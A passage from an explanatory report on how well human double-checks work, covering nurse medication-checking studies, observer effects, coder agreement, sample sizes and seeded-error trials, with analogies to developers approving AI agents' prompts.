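odds ratio = 0.41 ÷ 0.59 = 0.70.

A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they were lower for double-checked doses. The published ratio is 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.95. It differs slightly from the simple calculation because the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, and for the fact that each nurse gave many doses. The fall in errors from 37 to 29 is about 22%, not the 29% that a ratio of 0.71 might suggest, because the ratio compares odds.

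For doses that required a double-check, the odds ratio was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. Because the interval includes 1, the data do not show a difference, but they don't rule one out either, since they are compatible with odds a third lower or a fifth higher. The estimate is uncertain partly because nurses complied so often that only 231 doses were left for comparison. Just 36 of the double-checks were independent, so the result applies almost entirely to primed ones.

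Neither figure establishes whether double-checking prevented errors, because doses were not randomly assigned to be checked. Where the check was optional, nurses were more likely to ask for one if they were not multitasking, and a nurse doing one thing at a time may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but could not adjust for things they had not recorded, such as whether a nurse felt unsure about a dose. If nurses asked for checks on the doses they found hardest, double-checking might have been more useful than the figures suggest.

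The two confidence intervals overlap too much to conclude that checks work only when nurses choose to do them. The medicines were also different, and the optional group had about half as many errors per dose.

### What other ward studies counted

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found reported adherence between 52% and 97% of doses. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones, so it is unclear how many of the others would have found adherence nearer to 1% under the Sydney definition.

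Some of the spread comes from where the observer looked. The 97% matches a small Australian study by Manias and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues summarise. In that study, a colleague checked newly qualified nurses' preparation of designated medicines in 97% of cases, but checked at the bedside in only 80%. The nurses were already in the medication room, and a bedside check took an extra trip.

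Koyama and colleagues judged only three of the 13 studies to be of good quality. In one, Härkänen and colleagues observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital and found fewer errors with double-checking (odds ratio 0.44), but they did not define what counted as a double-check. Another found no significant association, and the third reported only adherence to double-checking. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors.

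ISMP, which recommends independent double-checks for selected high-risk medicines, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but, as the title suggests, did not want hospitals to abandon the practice. The two positions are closer than they look, because if most of the checks in these studies were primed, a weak result is little evidence about the independent checks that ISMP recommends. Nor does it show that they work. Ward studies are unlikely to provide that evidence while independent checks remain so rare, but simulation trials could, because they can require staff to check independently.

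The Dutch national guideline for giving injections and infusions in hospitals calls for a second nurse at the bedside. *Tweede controle bij het toedienen van high-risk medicatie* (Van Stralen, Schutijser and colleagues, 2021), a report on this second check, summarises two rounds of observation. A second person checked the medicine in 53% of cases in 2011–12 and 48% in 2015–16. These rates are far below the 93.5% in Sydney, but the Dutch figures cover only injectable medicines, and the bedside rule may have made the check harder to complete.

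The second Dutch round also shows that measured compliance depends heavily on whether an auditor counts steps or whole procedures. In *Nurse compliance with a protocol for safe injectable medication administration*, Schutijser, Klopotowska and colleagues (2018) report that nurses at 16 hospitals correctly completed an average of 7.6 of the protocol's nine steps, or 84%, but completed all nine for only 22% of the 372 doses observed.

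Van Stralen and colleagues had hoped to measure compliance from hospitals' electronic records but could not get a reliable figure, so they asked nurses instead. Of the nurses, 53% said they always or almost always managed the second check. Only 8% of that group said a colleague always or almost always went with them to the patient. Many of them evidently counted the check as done even when no colleague had come to the bedside.

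### The steps that nurses skipped

Alsulami (2013), in *Medication errors in children*, a doctoral thesis, recorded each step of the double-check separately. He watched nurses give 2,000 doses to 876 patients at the Derbyshire Children's Hospital in England, where every medicine required a double-check. These are some of his results:

| Step | Doses for which nurses completed it |
|---|---|
| Measuring the dose | 99% |
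| Confirming the drug | 98% |
| Confirming the patient's identity | 96% |
| Both nurses present when the patient received the medicine | 83% |
| Checking the speed of an intravenous injection | 71% of intravenous doses |
| Labelling the syringes used to flush the line | 67% of intravenous doses |
| Calculating the dose separately | 30% |
| Both nurses signing the record | 99% |

The calculation was the only step that the two nurses explicitly had to do independently, and it had by far the lowest rate. The 98% for confirming the drug could include many checks in which one nurse had already told the other what it was. The 30% in Derby does not contradict the 1.0% in Sydney, because Alsulami measured independence for one step, while Westbrook and colleagues required it for every step they could see.

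The 30% for calculations may be too low, because Alsulami could not see a nurse do a sum mentally. He found no dosing errors among the 2,000 doses, so he had no example of an error a second calculation could have caught. The 71% may also be too low, because he divided by all 302 intravenous doses, and some may have been slow infusions for which injection speed was irrelevant.

Nurses completed most steps more often at weekends, including separate calculations, which they did for 48% of doses, compared with 25% on weekdays. Alsulami suggests this was because they had fewer interruptions. But both nurses were at the bedside for only 68% of weekend doses, compared with 87% on weekdays. An overall compliance score could therefore have been higher at weekends even though both nurses were at the bedside less often.

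### Signatures for doses that nobody watched

Alsulami's figures also provide good evidence that nurses signed for doses they had not watched. Both nurses signed for 1,987 doses, but both were present for only 1,667. Even if they signed for every dose they watched together, at least

1,987 − 1,667 = 320 doses

had two signatures although one or both nurses were absent when the patient received the medicine. That is 16% of all the doses. The same subtraction gives at least 12% on weekdays and 31% at weekends.

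Hospital policy allowed parents to give medicines if both nurses watched, but in 64 cases a parent gave the medicine with no nurse watching. Across the audit, 13 doses lacked one or both signatures, so at least 51 of those 64 were signed for by two nurses who had not seen the child take the medicine. Alsulami counted the 64 cases as errors, which brought his overall error rate to 9.6%. He noted that they were departures from policy rather than mistakes with the medicine itself, and that the rate would be 6.4% without them.

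This evidence is stronger than staff's later recollections could be, because Alsulami recorded on the spot both the signatures and who was present. However, it comes from one observer at one hospital. The subtraction gives only a minimum, because he published totals for each step rather than data for each dose. It also does not show that the absent nurse had checked nothing. A nurse may have helped to prepare the medicine carefully and believed that the signature covered only that, as some did at the trust that Furniss and colleagues visited.

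The evidence on when nurses sign is weaker because it comes mainly from interviews. Van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues (2024) spoke to 77 nurses on ten Dutch wards for *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration*. Nurses who expected to give a medicine alone sometimes signed for the bedside check in advance, while a colleague was checking the preparation. Others described a second nurse visiting the patient up to 30 minutes after the dose, or checking it at the change of shift.

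The researchers had also planned to observe the wards, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Nurses have little reason to invent shortcuts that make them look careless, so these practices almost certainly happen, but the interviews cannot show how often. An observer could find out by recording when nurses do the second check, give the dose and add each signature.

### Why nurses check together

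Nurses most directly cite time pressure. Van Stralen and colleagues report that nurses shared information about the medicine to speed up the bedside check. In Sydney, checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes even though most were primed, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. One Dutch nurse said that on night shifts each nurse was responsible for fifteen patients, and often nobody was free to check a medicine.

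On eight of the ten Dutch wards, nurses decided which doses needed a second check. They were more likely to ask for one if the patient was very ill or the calculation was difficult, and less likely if they knew the medicine well. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but it relies on nurses recognising which doses are risky, and a nurse who confidently misreads a familiar label will see no reason to ask for a check.

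Many nurses may also not know that a joint check falls short of the policy. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined policies from 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence mattered. The study also surveyed medication safety officers. One thought that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Another said staff did not understand that they had to check against the prescription, not just against what the first nurse had told them. These are the officers' impressions rather than observations, but they describe the same habit that the Sydney observers recorded.

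Staff can feel sure they understand a policy without being able to describe it. In Alsulami's questionnaire at the Derby hospital, 40 of 48 nurses said they had clear and exact knowledge of the double-checking process. But when 35 nurses wrote down a definition of it, only one of the definitions matched the hospital's policy.

Unclear wording is a less convincing explanation in Sydney, where the policy explicitly required independent checks. Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that some nurses may not have read it, but they also question whether independent checks are practical on a large scale in busy wards. The policy required the second nurse to do the check in front of the first, so the two would have had to avoid telling each other what was in the syringe, several times a shift.

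Electronic records may discourage nurses from double-checking at all, because both nurses have to log in. Westbrook and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.72 for required double-checks with the electronic system compared with paper charts, and described the checks as 28% less likely. The real difference was probably much smaller, because if nurses double-checked 94% of doses with paper charts, an odds ratio of 0.72 would mean they double-checked about 92% with the electronic system.

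Nurses also blame interruptions. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), an earlier study of 4,271 doses on adult wards in Sydney, provides some support for this. Nurses departed from at least one procedure in 85% of doses with three interruptions and 70% of doses with none, so fewer interruptions would have removed only a small part of the problem. The study does not give a separate figure for double-checks.

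In research that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones and sometimes struggled to find a second checker they could approach or trust. A junior nurse who hears a senior colleague state the dose may find it easier to agree than to work it out again from the chart.

Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured when a colleague checked their work, because it eased the burden of responsibility. A nurse who is worried about a dose may want to talk it through with someone, but the rule on independence forbids that conversation until the second nurse has finished checking.

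## Observer effects, agreement between observers and sample size

The Sydney nurses who double-checked 93.5% of doses knew someone was watching them, and may have been more careful than usual. Another observer might have coded some of their checks differently, and another group of nurses might have produced a different figure. The auditor needs some idea of how large each of these errors could be before anyone acts on an observed rate.

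### How much watching changes behaviour

The *observer effect*, often called the Hawthorne effect, is a change in people's behaviour caused by being watched. To measure it, researchers need to know what people do when no observer is there. Hand hygiene is convenient to study because a dispenser can count how often people use it.

Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system that recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub on two hospital units for eight months and tracked the hospital's hygiene auditors. Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight. In the few minutes before the auditors arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the higher rate was not due to auditors choosing busy places to stand. The increase occurred in hallways,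 with no significant change inside patients' rooms.

These figures count uses of a dispenser, whether or not the person needed to clean their hands at that moment, so they do not show that compliance tripled. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of two intensive care rooms in São Paulo, comes closer to measuring compliance because its infrared system also counted the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. In one phase, human observers recorded 64.7% compliance and the system recorded 70.6% at the same time. With no observer present, an upgraded version of the system recorded 40.3%. Some of that 30-point drop may have causes other than the observers' absence, since the upgraded system ran day and night.

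Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, report a smaller effect in a German intensive care unit. A trained student openly watched two rooms on ten weekday mornings and recorded 70% adherence. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour during these sessions, and 2.6 times in the same rooms on mornings without an observer. Rahe and colleagues put the drop at 24% and estimated usual adherence at about 53%. But a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a third, which would put usual adherence nearer 47%. Both estimates assume that staff had as many reasons to clean their hands on mornings with an observer as on mornings without one.

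The effect ended as soon as the student left. It may also depend on who is watching, because a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% in the same unit over the years. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, also found a brief effect that varied with the time and the auditor's location. An auditor therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a figure measured in another workplace.

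According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the size of the observer effect depends on how often people have the opportunity to comply, how low compliance is to begin with and how easy it is to comply. On that reasoning, approval prompts could be very sensitive to observation. A developer who usually clicks through dozens of them a day can start reading them by spending a few more seconds on each, while a nurse who wants to do a proper double-check still has to find a free colleague.

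The evidence from medication rounds is more reassuring, though less direct. In *Validity and reliability of observational methods for studying medication administration errors* (Dean and Barber, 2001), two pharmacists watched nurses on two wards of a British hospital. The error rate did not change when they watched the same nurse repeatedly or after they stepped in to prevent a harmful error. Dean and Barber concluded that observation had not significantly affected the error rate.

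However, nobody could count the errors on unobserved rounds, so for those the researchers could only compare how often nurses had documented a reason for omitting a dose. If being watched made nurses more careful by the same amount on every round, the error rate would have stayed flat, but below its usual level. The study also counted errors rather than checks. Observation may well affect checks more, because a nurse can decide to call a colleague over but can't decide to stop misreading labels.

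Cockpit evidence is weaker still, because it comes from pilots predicting their own behaviour. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, asked 122 pilots at one Korean airline whether they would fly as usual during a LOSA. The pilots agreed very strongly that they would fly more normally if the observer had never been a manager or examiner (4.98 out of 5) and if their union ran the audit instead of the safety department (4.92). This supports LOSA's use of ordinary pilots as observers and its union sponsorship, but nobody checked how the pilots flew when observed.

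Observation can also affect who does the work. Captains flew 37 of the 60 flights in Dismukes and Berman's study, although pilots commonly take turns. Some captains may have chosen to fly because they knew an observer was coming, but bad weather or chance could also explain the imbalance.

### Why a low rate is stronger evidence than a high one

As with a LOSA, an observed rate of checking is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose being observed raises the rate by 0 to 30 percentage points. If an observer records 95% on a ward, the usual rate could be between 65% and 95%, so the ward may or may not have a serious problem. If the observer records 50%, the usual rate is between 20% and 50%, which is a serious problem anywhere in that range. For the same reason, the Sydney figure of 1.0% for independent checks is more trustworthy than the 93.5% for double-checks of any kind.

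A low rate of checking is persuasive only if the observer would have seen the checks, and observers can't see sums that nurses do in their heads. Staff may also put off difficult procedures until the observer has gone, so that the observed procedures are easier than usual.

To reduce the effect, an auditor can use colleagues as observers, as LOSA does, or keep the exact purpose vague. In *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, observers told nurses only that they were studying the medication process. An auditor can also observe covertly, but this could destroy the trust that a programme like LOSA needs, and staff sometimes spot the observer. *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, American guidance updated in 2022, advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure routine hand-cleaning rates.

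That advice is hard to follow for checks that leave no automatic record. For checks that do, the auditor can measure the observer effect by comparing observed occasions with similar unobserved ones. If flight recorders show that crews did full flight-control checks on 95% of flights with an observer and 80% of flights without one, the airline should suspect that the observer's other figures are also too high.

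### Whether two observers would give the same answer

*Inter-observer agreement* is how often two observers give the same event the same code. Two observers who code nearly everything as "checked" will often agree even if neither is paying attention. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing their agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders watch recordings of the same 100 approvals and judge whether the person scrutinised each request:

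| | Second coder: scrutinised | Second coder: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: scrutinised | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First coder: not | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 approvals, or 0.80. Each coder says "scrutinised" 70% of the time, so if their codes were unrelated, both would say it for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of approvals. Both would say "not" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and

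kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders' agreement is about halfway between the two. They should clarify what counts as scrutiny before coding more recordings. The observers in *Are Paediatric Nurses at Risk of Harm From Dosage Form Manipulation Practices*, who worked on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital, had to reach at least 0.7 on the main items before they began collecting data.

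Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every code is the same. Suppose two coders both say "scrutinised" for 90 of 100 approvals and disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying "unscrutinised" for 5 of them. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. The coders may still be competent, but the test can't show whether they would recognise an unscrutinised approval, because there were none that both considered unscrutinised. A training set should include plenty of good and bad examples.

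Kappa can also hide a difference in strictness between coders. Suppose all 20 disagreements in the table went the same way, so that the first coder marked 80 approvals as "scrutinised" and the second only 60. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55, even though the audit's result would be 80% or 60% depending on the coder. Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones found a similar problem in research on classroom teaching, where researchers tended to report agreement above 0.80 and pay little attention to the size of the differences between raters' scores. Publishing the whole table lets readers see any difference in strictness.

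Disagreement sometimes comes more from the coding scheme than from the coders. In *Medication Administration Evaluation and Feedback Tool*, Coombes, Keogh and colleagues tested a form for assessing nurses on recorded scenarios. Agreement between assessors was 82%, but assessors who coded a scenario again matched their own earlier codes only 84% of the time, so replacing an inconsistent assessor would have made little difference to those figures.

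Agreement between coders can change during a long audit, so coders need retesting. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, the three pharmacists who reviewed prescriptions began with a minimum kappa of 0.77 on the type of error and reached 0.95 a year later. In other projects, agreement could fall as coders develop their own habits.

The second coder should also see a reasonable spread of the material. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a second nurse recoded one of 15 simulations, and kappa for medication errors was 0.86. Agreement was good for that simulation, but this is weak evidence about the other 14. Recoding randomly selected short clips from every session would be more informative for the same amount of work.

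Live audits often have just one observer, as in the NASA cockpit study, so nobody can calculate agreement between observers. An organisation can still compare observers' average results on similar work. The FAA suggests that experienced outsiders make up 10% to 20% of a LOSA team, partly as a "control group". If the outsiders record twice as many missed checks as the airline's own pilots, the team should find out why before combining the figures.

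Even when two observers agree perfectly, both may be wrong because they are applying a poor definition. Definitions also differ between studies. McLeod, Barber and Franklin (2013) found that only 6 of 16 studies counted a dose given at the wrong time as an error (*Methodological variations and their effects on reported medication administration error rates*). Two teams could therefore each have a kappa near 1 and still report very different error rates for the same ward.

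### How many checks to observe

If observations are independent of one another, the number needed to estimate a rate is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate near 90% to within 5 points, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138 observations.

The FAA recommends at least 50 observations per fleet. With 50 independent flights, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a rate near 90% and 14 for a rate near 50%. A sample of this size is enough to find a widespread problem but not to track a modest improvement.

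The FAA's example of progress is less convincing for this reason. An imaginary airline finds unstable approaches on 16% of flights, changes its procedures, finds 12% three years later and concludes that the changes worked. If each audit covered 150 flights, the airline would have found 24 unstable approaches and then 18. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 4. The airline would need to observe nearly 1,200 flights in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 16% to 12%.

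Observations of the same person are rarely independent. The two pilots in the Bedford accident had skipped or cut short the control check before nearly every takeoff, so watching them 50 times would have revealed little about anyone else. The *intra-person correlation* measures how similar one person's checks are to each other. At 0, two checks by the same person are no more alike than checks by two different people. At 1, each person either always makes the check or never does, so a second observation of the same person adds no information.

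To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where *m* is the number of observations per person and *r* is the intra-person correlation. With ten observations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 138 observations become about 263. Here is how the total changes with the number per person:

| Observations per person | Multiplier | Total observations | People needed |
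|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 138 | 138 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 194 | 39 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 263 | 27 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 539 | 18 |

Watching more people is usually better than watching the same people more often, unless each visit takes a long time to arrange. If the aim is to describe a larger workforce, an audit of fewer than 14 people can't reach the 5-point margin at this correlation, however often observers watch each person. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so a small pilot audit should check it. Observations can also cluster by crew, ward or observer. For example, if one strict observer codes a third of the sample, that strictness affects all of those observations.

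The true failure rate may be above zero even if an observer sees no missed checks. The *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit on this rate. If the rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3 ÷ *n*. After 60 checks without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. If the 300 checks came from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.1 between checks by the same person, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent observations, and the limit would be nearer 2%. The calculation applies only to behaviour under observation, so the rate when nobody is watching could be higher.

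### Whom to watch, and when

A large sample does not help much if it all comes from weekday mornings. The single observer in *Impact of a Bundle of Interventions*, a study of how intensive care nurses prepared medicines, did not watch at night or on weekends, when conditions can be very different. *Introduction of an electronic monitoring system for monitoring compliance* found that a workload index in another intensive care unit was five times as high between 2 pm and 4 pm as between 4 am and 6 am. Double-checks are not necessarily easier during quiet hours, though, because there may be fewer colleagues to ask.

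The auditor can list every shift in the period, group the shifts by type and choose some at random from each group. On each chosen shift, they pick a person at random from those on duty and stop observing after a fixed number of checks. This avoids a common weakness of convenience samples, in which observers follow whoever is available and willing. The auditor should also record refusals.

The simplest way to estimate an overall rate is to sample in proportion to the work. The FAA advises an airline with 30% of its departures on one type of aircraft to make about 30% of its observations on that type. It also recommends waiting at least a year after a major accident before observing, because pilots will be unusually sensitive to observation.

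Proportional sampling can leave too few cases of rare but dangerous work. Suppose 10% of an agent's approval prompts involve deleting data or sending it outside the company. A proportional sample of 200 would include only 20 of these, so an auditor might take 100 risky prompts and 100 routine ones. If people scrutinise 60 of the risky prompts and 95 of the routine ones, the simple average is 77.5%, but this gives the risky prompts too much weight. The estimate for all prompts is

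0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%.

The auditor should report the 60% separately, since the overall figure almost completely conceals it.

### Missed checks and people who miss them

Audits can report the share of required checks that were performed (a rate per opportunity) or the share of people who perform them (a rate per person), and the two can differ. Suppose nine developers each receive 20 approval prompts and scrutinise them all, while a tenth receives 120 and scrutinises none. Nine out of ten developers always make the check, but only 180 of the 300 prompts, or 60%, are scrutinised. The rate per opportunity better indicates how much unchecked work gets through. The rate per person shows that the problem lies with one developer, or perhaps with a job that produces too many prompts for anyone to read.

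If 5% of crews miss a callout, the FAA suggests looking at those crews, but if 50% miss it, the problem is probably the procedure. The same overall rate can result from a few people always missing a check or from everyone missing it occasionally, and an auditor needs several observations of each person to tell which. Even ten may not be enough, because someone who misses one check in ten at random has a 35% chance of performing all ten observed checks.

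The share of people who miss at least one check rises with the number of observations. Someone who misses 10% of checks has a 65% chance of at least one miss over ten observations. Comparing two departments on this measure is therefore fair only if the auditor observes the same number of checks per person in both.

### What an observer cannot see

More observers and larger samples will not show what someone was thinking. Even eye tracking can't rule out that a person looked at something without noticing it, and a person who pays attention may still not understand what they see. For example, a developer may read every word of a command without realising that one option makes it delete the subfolders too. The same limits apply to eye-tracking studies of people supervising AI agents.

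An observer can rule out a proper check from visible behaviour more easily than confirm one. If a developer approves a 200-line script after two seconds without opening it, they have not read it, but keeping it open for three minutes would not prove that they had. A short look can be enough for a familiar command, so a minimum reading time would need to depend on the text and whether the person had seen it before.

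Coders should first record what they can see, such as whether the person opened the file, scrolled to the end or recalculated the dose on paper. They can then apply a written rule for which of these actions count as a check. Readers who disagree with the rule can recalculate the result, which they could not do if coders had recorded only "scrutinised".

The auditor can also ask people to explain what they have just approved. These questions are best left until the final observation, because a developer who expects to be questioned will probably read the next prompt more carefully.

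## Testing whether a completed check catches errors

An observer can watch two nurses complete every step of a double-check without learning whether they would have noticed a wrong dose. Because most doses are right, a careless check usually has the same result as a careful one. If the dose is wrong and both nurses miss it, the observer may well miss it too.

Researchers can fill this gap with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that they place in a simulation or study task. Since they know how many errors there are, they can calculate

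detection rate = seeded errors found ÷ seeded errors that people had a chance to find.

The rate at which completed checks catch errors can be very different from the rate at which people perform them. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient. Twenty-one pairs had to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. All 21 pairs double-checked it as instructed, so an observational audit would have put compliance at 100%, but only 7 (33%) noticed that the dose was wrong.

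The other 22 pairs gave midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check, and 2 of them (9%) noticed the wrong dose. The researchers also planted a vial of the wrong drug. Every pair in the double-check group noticed it, compared with 54% in the single-check group.

These results only weakly favour double-checking. The odds ratio for finding the dose error was 5.0 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 27.74), so the data are just compatible with no difference. The two groups also gave different drugs, and nurses may take more care over insulin whatever the policy requires.

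### The 2026 trial of independent double-checks

The Sydney ward study could not show whether independent double-checks work, because nurses hardly ever did them. Westbrook led that study and a later randomised simulation trial at Macquarie University, and describes the trial in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) as the first to test whether double-checks catch more errors when they are independent.

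In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Every pair prepared and gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double-checks. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. Because the same nurses used both methods, neither method had the advantage of better nurses. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a seeded error.

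| Nurses | Errors found with single checks | Errors found with independent double-checks | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Early-career (under five years) | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

The last column gives the ratio of the two detection rates after statistical adjustment. For all nurses, double-checking found 11% more errors by this measure. This figure is easy to confuse with the unadjusted gap of 11.4 percentage points, which is a 17% increase.

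Experienced nurses clearly benefited from the second check. Early-career nurses found fewer errors with it, but the adjusted ratio is close to 1, so it is safer to conclude that the check made no detectable difference to them. When checking alone, early-career nurses did better than experienced nurses, and Westbrook reports this difference as significant.

Independent double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, with a confidence interval from about two to eight minutes.

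### Less effort on a shared task

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. In the classic experiments, people clapped more quietly or pulled less hard on a rope when others did it with them. A nurse who knows that a colleague will check the same dose might look less carefully.

The Macquarie researchers compared how many errors nurses found when checking alone with how many they found as the first of two checkers. The first checker is a better comparison than the second because, like a nurse checking alone, they start with an unchecked medicine. The main difference is that the first checker knows somebody else will check it afterwards.

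Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Alone, they found 73 of every 100 errors. If the same ratio applies to the unadjusted rates, they found about 58 when checking first. The pair found 67, so the second nurse would have made up for about 9 of the 15 errors lost by sharing the task.

Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This seems to contradict the trial's main result, that pairs found more errors overall. The 10% presumably describes how well individual nurses performed as first checkers, not what the two nurses found between them.

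The trial's evidence of loafing was the number of errors found, but a first checker might find fewer for other reasons, such as having to follow an unfamiliar procedure. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured effort more directly. Participants searched for the letter E in blurred images made to resemble mammograms. They had to sharpen each part of an image by moving a mouse over it, so the computer recorded how much of the image they searched and for how long. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair.

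Cymek found no loafing when second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks. First and second inspectors searched about as much of each image, and for about as long, as people working alone.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. Part of the gap may therefore exist because first inspectors worked harder, knowing that a colleague would see their marks. In earlier research, Cymek found a much larger drop in effort among second inspectors who saw their partner's results while also doing other tasks, as nurses on a busy ward often do.

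### How many errors two people should catch

Suppose each of two checkers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker also misses 30% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

They therefore catch 91%. By the same reasoning, a third independent checker would raise the figure to 97.3%. Cymek gives this calculation but cautions that people checking the same work are rarely completely independent. The more general formula is

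errors missed by both = errors missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

In a primed check, shared information can make the second checker more likely to miss the errors that the first missed. If the first checker misses 30% of all errors and the second misses 60% of those, instead of 30%, the pair miss 18% of all errors. If the second checker always accepts the first one's answer, the pair miss 30%, the same as the first checker alone.

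Two checkers can also miss the same errors without ever speaking to each other, because some errors are harder to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50%. Each checker misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 9% of the errors. Instead, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which averages 13%.

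In the Macquarie results, single checks missed 33.7% of errors across all nurses, so two independent checkers should have missed 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%.

| Nurses | Predicted for two independent checkers | Found in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Early-career | 92.7% | 67.0% |

The pairs missed 22.3% of errors, about twice the predicted share. The rows for the two experience groups give rougher estimates because they are based on the assumption that both nurses in a pair were equally good at finding errors.

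The procedure told nurses to check separately, so shared information is not the obvious explanation. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to find, and loafing may have contributed. But loafing by the first checker cannot explain the whole shortfall among early-career nurses. Even if first checkers found only 58% of errors, a second checker who found 73% of the rest would have brought the total to about 89%. The second check must have added much less than it would have if the two nurses had missed errors independently.

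The results of Cymek's first experiment were much closer to the formula. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, so two independent inspectors should have found about 64%, and pairs found 70.9%. The partners had no contact, because their computers were not really connected and Cymek combined their results afterwards. The formula may therefore be a good guide when two people work independently, but nurses who share a room, a chart and a set of habits are not independent.

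The pairs in Douglass and colleagues' simulation also found more errors than predicted. Two independent checkers as good as the single-check group would have found about 17% of the dose errors and 79% of the wrong vials, but the double-check group found 33% and 100%. With so few pairs, this could be chance. It could also mean that the nurses were more careful with insulin, in which case the second check accounts for less of the difference.

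### Which errors the check can find

A detection rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. White and colleagues tested this in a 2010 simulation of chemotherapy. ISMP cites the study in support of specific checklists. Ten nurses each acted as the second checker for 14 infusion pumps, using their unit's existing checklist for seven and a revised one for the other seven. Actors played patients and interrupted the nurses.

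| Seeded error | Found with the old checklist | Found with the revised checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed incorrectly | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | 15% | 80% |
| Label does not match the order | 45% | 60% |
| Order is clinically inappropriate | 0% | 0% |

The large improvement in detecting wrong-patient errors came from one added item, which told nurses to compare the name and record number on the patient's armband with the label. The old form had an armband instruction at the top, but nurses on the unit did not routinely follow it. The other differences between the checklists were not statistically significant.

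The revised form also reminded nurses to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but they still found none of the inappropriate orders. The nurses were good at comparing one number with another, but the reminder did not get them to judge whether the number itself was right. The second nurses in HSIB's dalteparin case faced the same difficulty, although several did question the dose.

White and colleagues had also tried to make the check more independent by having nurses copy the settings from the pump before looking at the order. This did not help the nurses find pump errors. The researchers suspected that it had only reversed the bias, because a nurse who has just copied down a wrong setting may expect to see the same value on the order.

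The old checklist would have scored 90% if the simulation had included only pump errors, and zero if it had included only inappropriate orders. An auditor should therefore choose errors that could cause the harm the check is supposed to prevent, and report a separate detection rate for each kind of error.

### How a simulation differs from a ward

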